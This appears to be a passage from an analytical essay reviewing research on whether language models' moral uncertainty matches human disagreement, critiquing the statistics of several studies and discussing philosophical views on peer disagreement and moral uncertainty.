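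### The evidence on moral questions

Contextual MoralChoice, a set of scenarios that Sauter and Schirmer built from MoralChoice, comes closest to this kind of test. They have answers from people and 22 models for 20 of its scenarios. The scenarios involve four moral rules: do not kill, do not deprive of freedom, do not break the law, and do your duty.

Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B were about as indecisive as people but matched their preferences no better than random guessing would. Yet their probability of breaking the rule differed from the human share by only 0.252 and 0.256 on average, and of the 22 models only DeepSeek-V3 had a smaller average gap, at 0.240. A probability near the middle is never very far from any human share, so these two models had small gaps despite mostly getting the preferences wrong. Sauter and Schirmer attribute the two models' indecision to random noise.

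Flipping a coin would probably have produced a smaller gap than any of the models did. The 12 scenarios that divided people fairly evenly may have been about 0.1 from an even split on average. In that case, the coin's gap would exceed 0.240, the smallest of any model, only if people's answers to the other eight scenarios were on average more lopsided than 95 to 5.

The cross-entropy scores support this suspicion. If h is the share of people who would break the rule and p is the model's probability of doing so, the score for one scenario is

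−h ln p − (1 − h) ln(1 − p),

and lower is better. An answer of exactly 50/50 scores ln 2, or 0.69, whatever people think. The 22 models scored between 0.74 (Llama 2) and 3.93 (a small Qwen3 model), and GPT-5.1 scored 3.44. So all of them did worse than a coin, if the scores use natural logarithms as is usual. (In bits, the coin would score 1 and seven models would beat it.)

GPT-4o mini had the opposite profile from Llama 2. It matched people's class of preference on 65% of the scenarios, the most of any model, but had a cross-entropy of 2.80 because its answers were so firm. Many scenarios lie near a boundary between classes, so two separate groups of 33 people would probably agree on only about 70% to 75% of the classes, and 65% looks close to that limit. GPT-4o mini's high score may also be luck. The models averaged 43%, and with 20 scenarios the standard error is about 11 percentage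 points. If all 22 models were equally good and their errors were independent, we would expect the best of them to score about 64%.

Sauter and Schirmer also describe cases where people and models differed in how firmly they held their answers. People barely changed their answers when the researchers added details to settled scenarios, such as obvious wrongdoing or the routine action of an institution. Models often shifted a good deal on the same scenarios, because their starting preferences were more cautious than the human consensus. The reverse happened with explicit commands. When a soldier had orders to stand down while civilians were at risk, every kind of added detail moved people strongly and hardly moved the models. These examples suggest that models match people poorly, but they concern how easily answers move rather than how evenly they split, as do the study's rank correlations,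 the highest of which is 0.61 for OpenHermes.

Kwon and colleagues compare models and people more coarsely, across nine types of trade-off in the self-driving car dilemmas. Their human data come from the Moral Machine, a large online survey in which people strongly preferred to save more lives but had no clear preference between swerving and staying on course. Most of the 32 models were about equally confident on both types of trade-off. This is weak evidence that the models' uncertainty doesn't match people's, because nine types are few and a type can include both easy and hard cases.

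### Weak correlations outside morality

Researchers have tested more directly whether models and people are unsure about the same items in tasks where models grade text. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models judge other models' answers. They took the probability a judge gave each possible score and asked whether the judge's scores were more spread out on items where human graders disagreed.

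On 961 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, the rank correlation for GPT-4o was between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on the method. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, it was between 0.14 and 0.24 when the model gave scores, and about zero when it said directly which answer was better.

These correlations are low, but the highest correlation possible with these data is also low. The published counts imply an average of about 2.6 human judges per comparison. If p is the share of all possible judges who would prefer one answer, two judges will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the comparisons, chance accounts for about 90% of the variation in whether two judges disagree. Even a model that had every p exactly right would then reach a correlation of only about √0.1, or 0.32. With three judges, it would reach about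 0.45. Under this assumption, a result of 0.27 is more than half the highest possible correlation.

Wang and colleagues also report a case in which a model became much less uncertain, but its uncertainty matched human disagreement almost as well as before. When GPT-4o had to explain its reasoning before scoring answers on MT-Bench, the average spread of its scores fell by almost two thirds, from 0.116 to 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation between that spread and human disagreement fell only from 0.24 to 0.21.

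In HelpSteer2, a second dataset, several people rated each reply on five qualities. GPT-4o's spread correlated with the human spread at 0.36 for correctness, 0.32 for coherence and 0.24 for helpfulness, but at 0.02 for complexity and −0.01 for verbosity. The average spread was similar across all five qualities for both people and the model, so comparing averages alone would not have revealed the difference between correctness and verbosity.

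In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used many more human judges. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of replies. They compared the average human rating with scores from 56 language models, six reward models (which developers use in preference training) and four models prompted to act as judges. The correlations were substantially lower for the replies people disagreed about most.

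This test differs from match because Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether the models were unsure about those replies. Part of the fall in correlation is also arithmetic. When people's ratings of a reply run from 1 to 5, the average tends to land near the middle, so contested replies have similar averages and there is less variation for the models' scores to predict. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 across all replies, and the real differences between contested replies are half as large as those across all replies, with the same error in the models' scores. The correlation for contested replies would drop to 0.28 even if the models were no worse at judging them.

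### Adding noise inside the model

A simple way to make an overconfident model less certain is to randomly disturb its computation. Kwon and colleagues did this with dropout, which developers normally use only in training. They applied it to the models' attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the other tokens, and set a random 5% or 10% of them to zero while the models answered.

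They divide uncertainty into three quantities, and their result depends on what the averages run over. Let X be a scenario drawn at random from the 1,000 that they generated for one type of trade-off, let Y be the model's choice of "Case 1" or "Case 2", and let p be the model's probability of choosing Case 1 in a given scenario. Then

total entropy = H(average of p),
conditional entropy = average of H(p),
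mutual information = total entropy − conditional entropy,

where H is the usual two-option entropy and both averages run over the scenarios. Other researchers use the same three names for a different calculation, which averages over many versions of a model's parameters while the question stays fixed. Mutual information then measures how far the versions disagree about one question. In this study it measures how much the model's choice depends on which scenario it is given.

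Suppose there are only two scenarios:

| Probability of "Case 1" in each scenario | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The models in the top two rows are equally sure of each answer, but one always leans towards Case 1, while the other's choice changes with the scenario. Only the model in the bottom row is unsure about the individual questions.

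With dropout, total entropy and mutual information rose, while conditional entropy stayed about the same. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty per question, so on average the models were about as sure of each answer as before. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that lowering the models' confidence brought them closer to people. Dropout may have raised mutual information by weakening a tendency to answer "Case 1" regardless of the scenario. Random disturbance that pushed p up in some scenarios and down in others could also have raised it, without making the choices depend more on who was in the road.

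The models' preferences did move closer to people's on the measure that Kwon and colleagues used. For each of the nine types of trade-off, they estimated how much an attribute, such as being young, changed the chance that the car would spare someone. They then took the distance between the model's nine weights and the human ones:

distance = √(sum over the nine types of (human weight − model weight)²).

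At a dropout rate of 10%, the distance fell for 24 of the 32 models, rose for seven and stayed the same for one. Qwen3 1.7B had the largest fall, from 1.81 to 1.30.

Random answers alone can produce a fall like this. If a model answers at random in half of the scenarios, each of its weights is halved. If the human weight for fitness is 0.1 and the model's is 0.6, halving the model's weight cuts the gap from 0.5 to 0.2. Where people have a strong preference, random answers can widen the gap. If both weights are 0.6, halving the model's creates a gap of 0.3. Kwon and colleagues report that dropout could reduce alignment on age and species, and few people are unsure whether to save a person or a pet.

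Qwen3 8B tended to save the smaller group without dropout and the larger group with it. Noise alone doesn't explain this change, because random answers would have weakened the original preference without reversing it.

A small check with human raters doesn't settle whether the model and people are unsure about the same questions. Three people answered 100 questions, and the mean squared error between their averaged choices and those of Qwen3 1.7B fell from 0.369 to 0.263 with dropout. A model that gave every case a probability of one half would score 0.25 or less, because no human share is more than 0.5 away from one half. The model with dropout still did no better than that. The main comparison uses nine overall weights and has no human split for each scenario, so it can't show whether dropout made the model less certain where people disagree. Kwon and colleagues write that models should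 ideally learn moral uncertainty from their training data instead of having it injected afterwards.

### Training on split votes

An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024), tried to teach models directly how people's moral judgments split. It used Scruples, a 2021 collection of judgments in two parts. Dilemmas has 10,000 pairs of actions, and paid annotators chose the less ethical action in each pair. Anecdotes has 32,000 stories from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole with its users' verdicts. The researchers trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on these judgments and compared the models' probabilities with people's on questions held back for testing.

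One pair of actions shows the problem that further training was meant to fix. One action was posting amateur work on a piano forum, and the other was being angry with a boyfriend for not trusting you about where you were. Most annotators (80%) thought the anger was less ethical. Before the further training, Mistral 7B gave a 95% probability that the piano post was less ethical, while GPT-4 gave a 99.8% probability that the anger was. GPT-4 agreed with the majority but gave almost no probability to the minority's answer. Its cross-entropy on this pair is 1.25 and Mistral's is 2.37, both worse than the 0.69 a 50/50 answer would get.

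The training lowered the average cross-entropy:

| Model | Dilemmas, before | Dilemmas, after | Anecdotes, before | Anecdotes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |

On Dilemmas, the models' cross-entropy started out worse than the 0.693 that a 50/50 answer would score and ended up close to it, with two of the three still slightly worse after training. The most likely explanation is that their answers became less extreme on all the pairs. Cross-entropy can't fall below the average entropy of the human splits, so 0.69 would be close to the best possible score if people had split almost evenly on every pair. But Senthilkumar and colleagues report that BERT and RoBERTa, which are much older and smaller models, had achieved lower cross-entropy on this task, so the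 human splits were not all nearly even and contained information that the newly trained models had not picked up.

The Anecdotes results are better, especially for Llama. But forum users clear the poster more often than they blame them, and a model can improve its score a lot by matching that overall rate. If 70% of verdicts cleared the poster, a model that answered 70/30 to every story would score 0.61 on average, however much the split varied between stories. Llama's 0.601 is barely lower. Its training may have taught it how often users clear the poster but little about which stories divide users.

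Senthilkumar and colleagues put more weight on a second measure, the Dirichlet-multinomial loss, which scores a predicted distribution of opinion against the votes. It fell by 24% to 32% on Anecdotes and by 5% to 29% on Dilemmas. A model can lower this loss too by making less extreme predictions, so the drop doesn't show that the models became uncertain about the same questions as people. A rank correlation between the models' entropy and the annotators' would have tested this, but the study reports only averages.

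### Asking several models

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* describes a panel that combines answers from the ten models tested on the Moral Dilemma Dataset, instead of using repeated answers from one model. Each model judged the dilemma independently, then randomly chosen models gave more answers until there were as many as there were human verdicts. The panel's average gap was 0.22, compared with 0.23 for o1, the best single model.

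Part of a panel's advantage is simply arithmetic. Its share of "acceptable" answers is roughly the average of its members' shares, and an average can't be further from the human share than its members are on average. The ten models' gaps average 0.29, so a panel would have had a gap of 0.29 or less whatever its members had learned. Its actual gap of 0.22 shows that their errors partly cancelled, with some models too lenient on a dilemma and others too harsh.

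The panel did somewhat better than OpenAI's models on the dilemmas that divided people most, with a gap of about 0.30 compared with 0.34. That fits the idea that models from different companies reach opposite verdicts on hard cases, which would make the panel uncertain where people are divided. But the improvement is small. A panel that split 80/20 on a dilemma that divides people evenly would have a gap of 0.30.

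A larger panel may not do much better if its members resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The 50 most similar replies to a request came from about eight different models on average. If each model had a distinct style, they would have come from a single model. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models wrote that time is a river. These were creative tasks, and moral verdicts could vary more, as they did in the Reddit evaluation by Sachdeva and van Nuenen. But the models on a panel may still share a firm answer to a question that divides the public.

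### Giving each run its own values

Dynamic Moral Profiling, the method that *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* proposes, changes what the model is asked to weigh. The researchers counted how often each of their 60 values, such as honesty or autonomy, appeared in the human explanations. They estimated a separate distribution of values for each topic, such as family or work, and let it differ moderately from the overall one:

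G_t ~ Dirichlet(α G₀), with α = 10,

where G₀ contains the overall frequencies and G_t those for topic t. (A Dirichlet distribution is a standard way of drawing a random set of proportions that add up to 1, and a larger α keeps the draw closer to G₀.) For each human verdict on a dilemma, they drew a profile of a few values with weights, put it in the prompt, and asked the model to judge the dilemma with that profile in mind.

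This could plausibly make the model uncertain about the right questions. For example, a daughter might consider falsely telling her dying father that his estranged son has forgiven him. Profiles that put honesty first will count against the lie and those that put compassion first will count in its favour, so the verdicts will divide roughly as the profiles do. Honesty and compassion both count against stealing from her father, so the verdicts on that should agree. The profiles depend only on the topic, so any difference between two family dilemmas must come from how the sampled values apply to the facts of each. Random noise would make the verdict on stealing vary too.

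The results fit this account. The average gap fell from the panel's 0.22 to 0.08, and on the most contested dilemmas it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. This implies an average gap of about 0.09 in the other four bands of consensus. A model that was unsure about everything could not get these results, because answering by coin flip gives an average gap of 0.25 on this dataset. The gap is measured on each dilemma's own split, so an average of 0.08 leaves little room for the model to be unsure about the wrong questions. A small difference in average entropy would not rule that out. Profiles built from six broad moral foundations, a scheme from psychology, brought no improvement, so the specific values mattered.

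The average gap of 0.05 in the lowest band is hard to accept. With 32 independent runs per dilemma, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.07 on evenly divided dilemmas, and an average over more than 300 dilemmas is very unlikely to fall to 0.05 by luck. Either the runs were not independent or some other detail of the sampling differed from the description.

The profiles also come from people's explanations of the same dilemmas used to test the method. This risks leaking information about the test dilemmas into the profiles, though less than if each dilemma had its own profile, because the frequencies pool many dilemmas on a topic. Estimating the values from one set of dilemmas and testing on another would show whether the method generalises. The same test could also measure the rank correlation between the model's entropy and people's within each topic, alongside the average gap.

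## Whether a model's moral uncertainty should match human disagreement

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* gave each run of a model its own set of values, and the model's verdicts then split nearly the way a forum's users had. Whether developers should aim for this depends on why people disagree. People may disagree because a question is hard, but also because some of them are misinformed or stand to gain from one answer, and a model that reproduced the split would reproduce those faults too.

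### Reasons to want a match

Other people's conclusions are evidence about whether one's own reasoning has gone wrong. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher David Christensen gives the example of two friends working out each diner's share of a restaurant bill. They have equally good records at mental arithmetic, and neither is more tired or distracted, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that each friend should now be roughly equally confident in the two answers.

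He extends the argument to judgments that involve no exact calculation, such as weather forecasts. He thinks disagreement is common in morality, politics and philosophy because the evidence is thin or people respond to it badly. If so, an adviser should be less sure about assisted dying than about stopping for a pedestrian, since many people who have thought carefully about assisted dying reach opposite conclusions.

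The other argument for matching concerns the people who receive the answers. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes cases where a term has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the debate people would normally have about its meaning. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depicted "sex acts", a phrase that leaves it unclear whether the Bible counts.

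People also settle ambiguous questions for one another, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think a model's answer differs because one system answers many users, who often treat the answer as final. A court gives reasons and the losing party can appeal, but a chatbot's user usually has no such procedure.

They list nine possible harms. Each might arise in conversations about assisted dying, for example, where some people use "dignity" to mean the freedom to choose one's death and others use it to mean a worth that illness can't take away.

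| Level | Harm | If chatbots always gave "dignity" one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Deliberative closure | A daughter stops wondering what the word means to her mother |
| Process | Pedagogical erosion | Students get less practice in reasoning about unclear terms |
| Process | Displacement of interpretive authority | Developers settle a meaning that legislators and courts would have debated in public |
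| Output | Epistemic narrowing | Users never see the other meaning, or the cases that fit neither |
| Output | Normative smuggling | A value judgment looks like a neutral definition |
| Ecosystem | Interpretive lock-in | Later documents and data sets repeat the chosen meaning |
| Ecosystem | Monoculture | Different companies' models all give the same meaning |
| Ecosystem | Breakdown of shared meaning | A coalition that relied on the word's openness falls apart |
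| Ecosystem | Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People find it harder to leave a question open |

The work is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often these harms occur, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often pick one meaning to be useful. Their argument implies that a single reply has to show that people disagree to prevent these harms, which a model can fail to do even if its answers match the split in human opinion. If 52% of people would help a dying parent end her life and a model recommended helping in 52% of its runs, each user would still get one verdict and no sign of the dispute, and two sisters who asked about the same mother might get opposite advice.

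Variation between a model's answers could still be useful where users don't see it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation process, presented by Dave Wilner, in which a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. This works only if the verdicts differ because the case is borderline, rather than because the model is sensitive to certain wordings, and most studies of rewording do not distinguish these two causes.

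### Divided over one wrong, united behind another

In 1959 Swiss men voted on whether women should have the vote in federal elections, and 67% said no. In 1971 they voted again, and 66% said yes. The entropy of the split was about 0.92 bits the first time and 0.93 bits the second. A model that matched the voters would have been almost equally uncertain in both years, while favouring opposite answers. Yet the arguments for and against letting women vote were not evenly balanced in either year, and much of the disagreement came from men deciding whether to share a power that only they held.

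Near-unanimity can be just as misleading. When Gallup polled Americans in 1958, about 4% approved of marriage between black and white people. Counting everyone else as disapproving gives a 96/4 split, with an entropy of only 0.24 bits. A model that matched this split would have been nearly certain that such marriages were wrong.

Both examples work only if a majority can be mistaken about morality. Someone who thinks that right and wrong are whatever a society accepts would see no error for a model to copy. But they would have to conclude that excluding Swiss women from voting was right until enough men changed their minds.

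A defender of matching could answer that models should match only the disagreement that remains among informed and impartial people. That is a better target, but the available data don't measure it. Forum commenters and paid annotators are not selected for how carefully they have thought about a dilemma, and researchers who selected for this would have to decide whose thinking was careful.

### What disagreement between peers requires

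The disagreement that matters most is with an epistemic peer, someone whose evidence and reasoning are as good as one's own. Christensen defends the conciliatory view, on which one should move one's opinion towards that of a peer who disagrees. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a strict form, the equal weight view, on which a peer's conclusion counts as much as one's own.

Giving people equal weight is different from counting them. Suppose 100 peers consider a dying mother's request for help to end her life. Sixty of them think refusing is right, but each is only 55% sure. The other 40 think helping is right, and each is 95% sure, which leaves 5% for refusing. The average credence in refusing is

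0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.35.

A head count gives 60% for refusing, but the average of their credences favours helping.

Averaging isn't always right either. Christensen imagines dining with 17 people who all get $45, and says it would be grossly irrational to remain as sure of his own answer of $43 as before. A head count would give $43 one chance in 18. But if $43 and $45 were the only possibilities, and each of the 18 diners independently got the sum right 90% of the time, the odds against $43 would be 9¹⁶ to 1, or nearly two quadrillion to one. Moral opinions are much less independent, because people learn them from the same families, churches and newspapers, so a thousand people repeating one argument provide little more evidence than one person making it.

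Christensen also allows people to discount an opinion, as long as their reasons for doing so don't depend on the disputed question. Parents tend to overrate their children, for example, so a mother's certainty that her son is the best violinist in his school counts for little. We can discount the Swiss men's votes in the same way, because people tend to judge badly when their own power is at stake.

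Steadfast views give disagreement less weight. In a 2005 essay that Christensen quotes, Thomas Kelly argues that someone who has judged the evidence correctly can remain confident when a peer disagrees. On his view, whether the belief is rational depends on whether the peer has good reasons that the person has overlooked. Kelly imagines two worlds with the same arguments about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two after a predictor has guessed your choice. In one world opinion is evenly divided, and in the other everyone happens to find the case for one box convincing. He thinks a student should be equally confident in either world, because the arguments are the same.

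Christensen replies that actual disagreement makes it more likely that one has made a mistake, so the student in the divided world should be less confident. Kelly later moved to a middle position, arguing in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that what someone may believe depends on all the evidence, including the original arguments and the fact that a peer disagrees.

On Kelly's earlier view, human disagreement alone shouldn't affect a language model's moral confidence. If the arguments for helping a dying parent are strong, a model should favour helping, whatever share of the public agrees. Christensen's view implies that a model should usually be less sure where informed people disagree, all else being equal, but not that it should be 52% confident in a view because 52% of the public supports it.

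Another of Christensen's cases may matter more for current models. A doctor who calculates drug doses very reliably learns that she has taken a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such calculations. She must have her calculation checked, even if she is in the unaffected 1%. Evidence that one's judgment is unreliable is a reason for doubt whether or not anybody disagrees. A model whose verdict reverses when the order of the options is swapped is in a similar position, so it should be less sure of its verdict even if every person surveyed agrees with it.

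### One agent's credence across moral views

Moral philosophers use "moral uncertainty" for something that one person can have alone. Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, define it as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles rather than about morally relevant facts. Doubt about whether a patient's pain can be relieved is uncertainty about a fact. A person is morally uncertain if they know every relevant fact and still can't decide whether it is wrong to end a life to relieve pain.

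One way to describe the second person is to divide her credence among moral views. Suppose she gives 55% to a view on which helping her mother to die is slightly better than refusing, by 2 units, and 45% to a view on which it is much worse, by 10 units. A rule known as My Favorite Theory tells her to follow the view she finds most probable, so she should help. A rival rule tells her to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means weighting each view's assessment by her credence in it:

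0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 10 = −3.4.

The result is negative, so she should refuse.

The credences have an entropy of 0.99 bits, almost the maximum, but the rule gives the same answer every time. A model that reasoned this way would look completely certain in a survey that recorded only its verdicts. GPT-4 and the two Claude models that firmly refused the dying mother in MoralChoice could, in principle, have been weighing a serious moral risk. We can't tell from their answers whether they were, which is a reason to ask models for their considerations as well as their choices.

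The result depends heavily on the units. If the second view counted helping as worse by only 2 units, the total would be +0.2 and she should help. Comparing amounts of wrongness between rival theories is a central unsolved problem in this field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some philosophers avoid it by treating the choice as an election, in which moral theories rank the options and each theory's vote is weighted by the agent's credence in it.

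Other philosophers, called externalists, hold that what an agent ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her evidence about the facts, and that her moral uncertainty has no bearing on it. None of these positions sets an agent's credence in a moral view by the share of the public that holds it. She might reasonably raise her credence in a theory on learning that many careful people accept it, but how much she should raise it is a question for the philosophy of disagreement.

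### Three jobs with different standards

Much of the dispute over matching goes away once the model's task is clear. The model may have to predict how people would divide, report that a question is contested, or give its own view, and a good answer to one of these requests can be a bad answer to another. The daughter whose dying father asks whether his estranged son has forgiven him illustrates all three. The son has not forgiven him, but suppose 65% of adults surveyed in her country say she should tell her father that he has.

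**Predicting the split.** A researcher planning a study might ask a model what share of those adults would approve of the lie. The right answer is 65%, and squared error is a fair way to score the prediction. A prediction of 60% scores (0.60 − 0.65)² = 0.0025, while a prediction of 100% scores 0.1225. The model has to predict the survey result, including any prejudice in it, so the right prediction for Gallup's 1958 question was about 4%. The prediction also has to be for the right population, because the forum's commenters and their grandparents may answer differently.

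Matching human disagreement is itself the goal only when a model is asked to predict people's moral judgments. Yet researchers who measure the gap between a model's verdicts and people's usually ask the model what is right, then score its answers as though they were predictions. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o came much closer to real survey results when it described the split in one reply than when it answered many times as different respondents. A model asked to predict should therefore state the proportions instead of simulating individual respondents.

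**Reporting that the question is contested.** The daughter may want to know whether reasonable people would disagree with her. A good reply would say that many people would tell the lie to comfort a man who has little time left, and that many others think he is owed the truth or that nobody should put words in his son's mouth. The exact percentage matters little here, since a model that put support at 55% would be right that opinion is divided even if that figure were somewhat off. The model should avoid presenting a disputed question as settled, or a settled one, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, as disputed. A rank correlation between a model's reports and measured disagreement would test this better than the average gap between them.

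Counting opinions isn't enough even for reporting what people think. In 1958, a count would have led a model to report that Americans agreed about interracial marriage. This was true, but it would have misled anyone who took agreement to mean that the question was settled. A better report would have specified who agreed, and described the arguments of the minority and of people in countries without laws against interracial marriage.

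Numbers without reasons also influence people. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants saw only how a forum had split, which made some less confident and others more confident. Among those whose confidence could still rise, 25.9% became more confident without changing their verdict, compared with 8.6% in the control group. A conciliationist could defend some of these changes in confidence, but a steadfast philosopher would object that nobody had received a new reason. If a model includes each side's arguments when it reports a split, the user can judge them, whatever the right response to the split itself.

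**Giving its own view.** The daughter may instead ask what she should do. A model could answer that it is only moderately confident, but thinks she should not tell the lie, and that she could ring her brother or tell her father truthfully what she hopes for. This agrees with the 35%, which is not an error when the model is giving its own view. The advice should be judged by whether it follows from the reasons given, stays the same when the question is reworded, and changes when a relevant fact changes, for example if the father has said that he would rather be comforted than told the truth.

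A model's stated confidence in a moral claim should reflect the strength of the arguments, the quality of its own judgment and, on a conciliatory view of disagreement, the fact that thoughtful people disagree. If people split 65% to 35% on the claim, the model's confidence need not match either figure. Researchers have no answer key to check that confidence against, so they can test only whether the model handles it sensibly, for example by lowering it when given a good counterargument.

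| Job | A good reply about the lie | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the split | "About 65% of adults here would approve" | Closeness to the measured share, for a named population |
| Report the dispute | Opinion is divided, with the main reasons on each side | Contested questions described as contested, settled ones as settled |
| Give a view | Advice against the lie, with reasons and moderate confidence | Sound reasons, stable under rewording, sensitive to relevant facts |

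A single reply can give advice and also say that many people would disagree, as long as it keeps the two separate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest letting users switch between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives", which roughly separates the model's own view from a report of the dispute. A developer may also decide that a model should not give its own view on subjects such as abortion. The model could still describe the dispute accurately, and its lack of a stated view would reflect the developer's rule rather than the model's uncertainty.

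### What a good answer to a contested dilemma contains

Researchers who study moral competence mostly judge an answer by how it reaches its conclusion. Kilov and colleagues, whose framework MINT Research summarises, look for an answer that identifies the morally relevant features of a situation, weighs their importance, connects them to moral reasons, reaches a coherent judgment and recognises when information is missing. Missing information differs from moral uncertainty. Before advising the daughter, a model might need to know whether her brother is willing to speak to their father. Such facts could settle her choice without settling any dispute about lying.

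MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, takes a similar approach because many dilemmas have several defensible conclusions. Experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and an automated judge checks how many a reply meets. According to MINT Research, models averaged 77.5% on the criteria for avoiding harm but only 41.5% on those for logical reasoning. A reply can therefore avoid harm without giving a sound argument for its conclusion.

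Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this result makes models look worse than they are. They define moral reasoning as identifying relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations when they conflict, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. MoReBench had compared models' free-form essays with checklists written by philosophers. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists too, for 100 of the dilemmas.

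| Model | Score of the model's essays | Philosophers' criteria covered by the model's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

If these figures are right, models can list many considerations that they leave out of their essays. A user with a contested dilemma may therefore see only some of the arguments the model could have given. Zhu and Lazar add that a good essay shouldn't include every consideration, since its purpose is to organise the relevant ones into a coherent analysis.

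The small models' results suggest that the checklist test is too easy. Llama 3.1 8B covered more of the philosophers' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is unlikely if the test measures insight into particular cases. Generic items, such as considering everyone affected, may match some criterion in almost any dilemma. Researchers could check this by scoring each checklist against the criteria for a different dilemma. If coverage stayed high, the checklists would contain little that is specific to their own dilemmas.

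The models' lists also mentioned uncertainty more often than the philosophers' did. Across 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 829 items about epistemic humility, such as the limits of one's perspective, that appeared only in the models' lists, and 285 that appeared only in the philosophers'. The models may recognize that the dilemmas are hard, or this could be another result of training them to use careful language. To tell which, one would have to check whether such items are more common for dilemmas that divide people.

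Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own rules. Two models rewrote them in more general terms, and the average essay score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Broader criteria are easier to meet, so some rise was inevitable. But with the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 90.2%. Such a small gap between a very small model and a leading one makes the scores weak evidence of how well either reasons.

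The ability that matters most to someone asking for advice, making a recommendation that follows from the considerations before it, is the least tested. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that checklists can't measure it. They also point out that nobody has compared models with people on the free-form task, so a score of 60% could be better or worse than a thoughtful person's.
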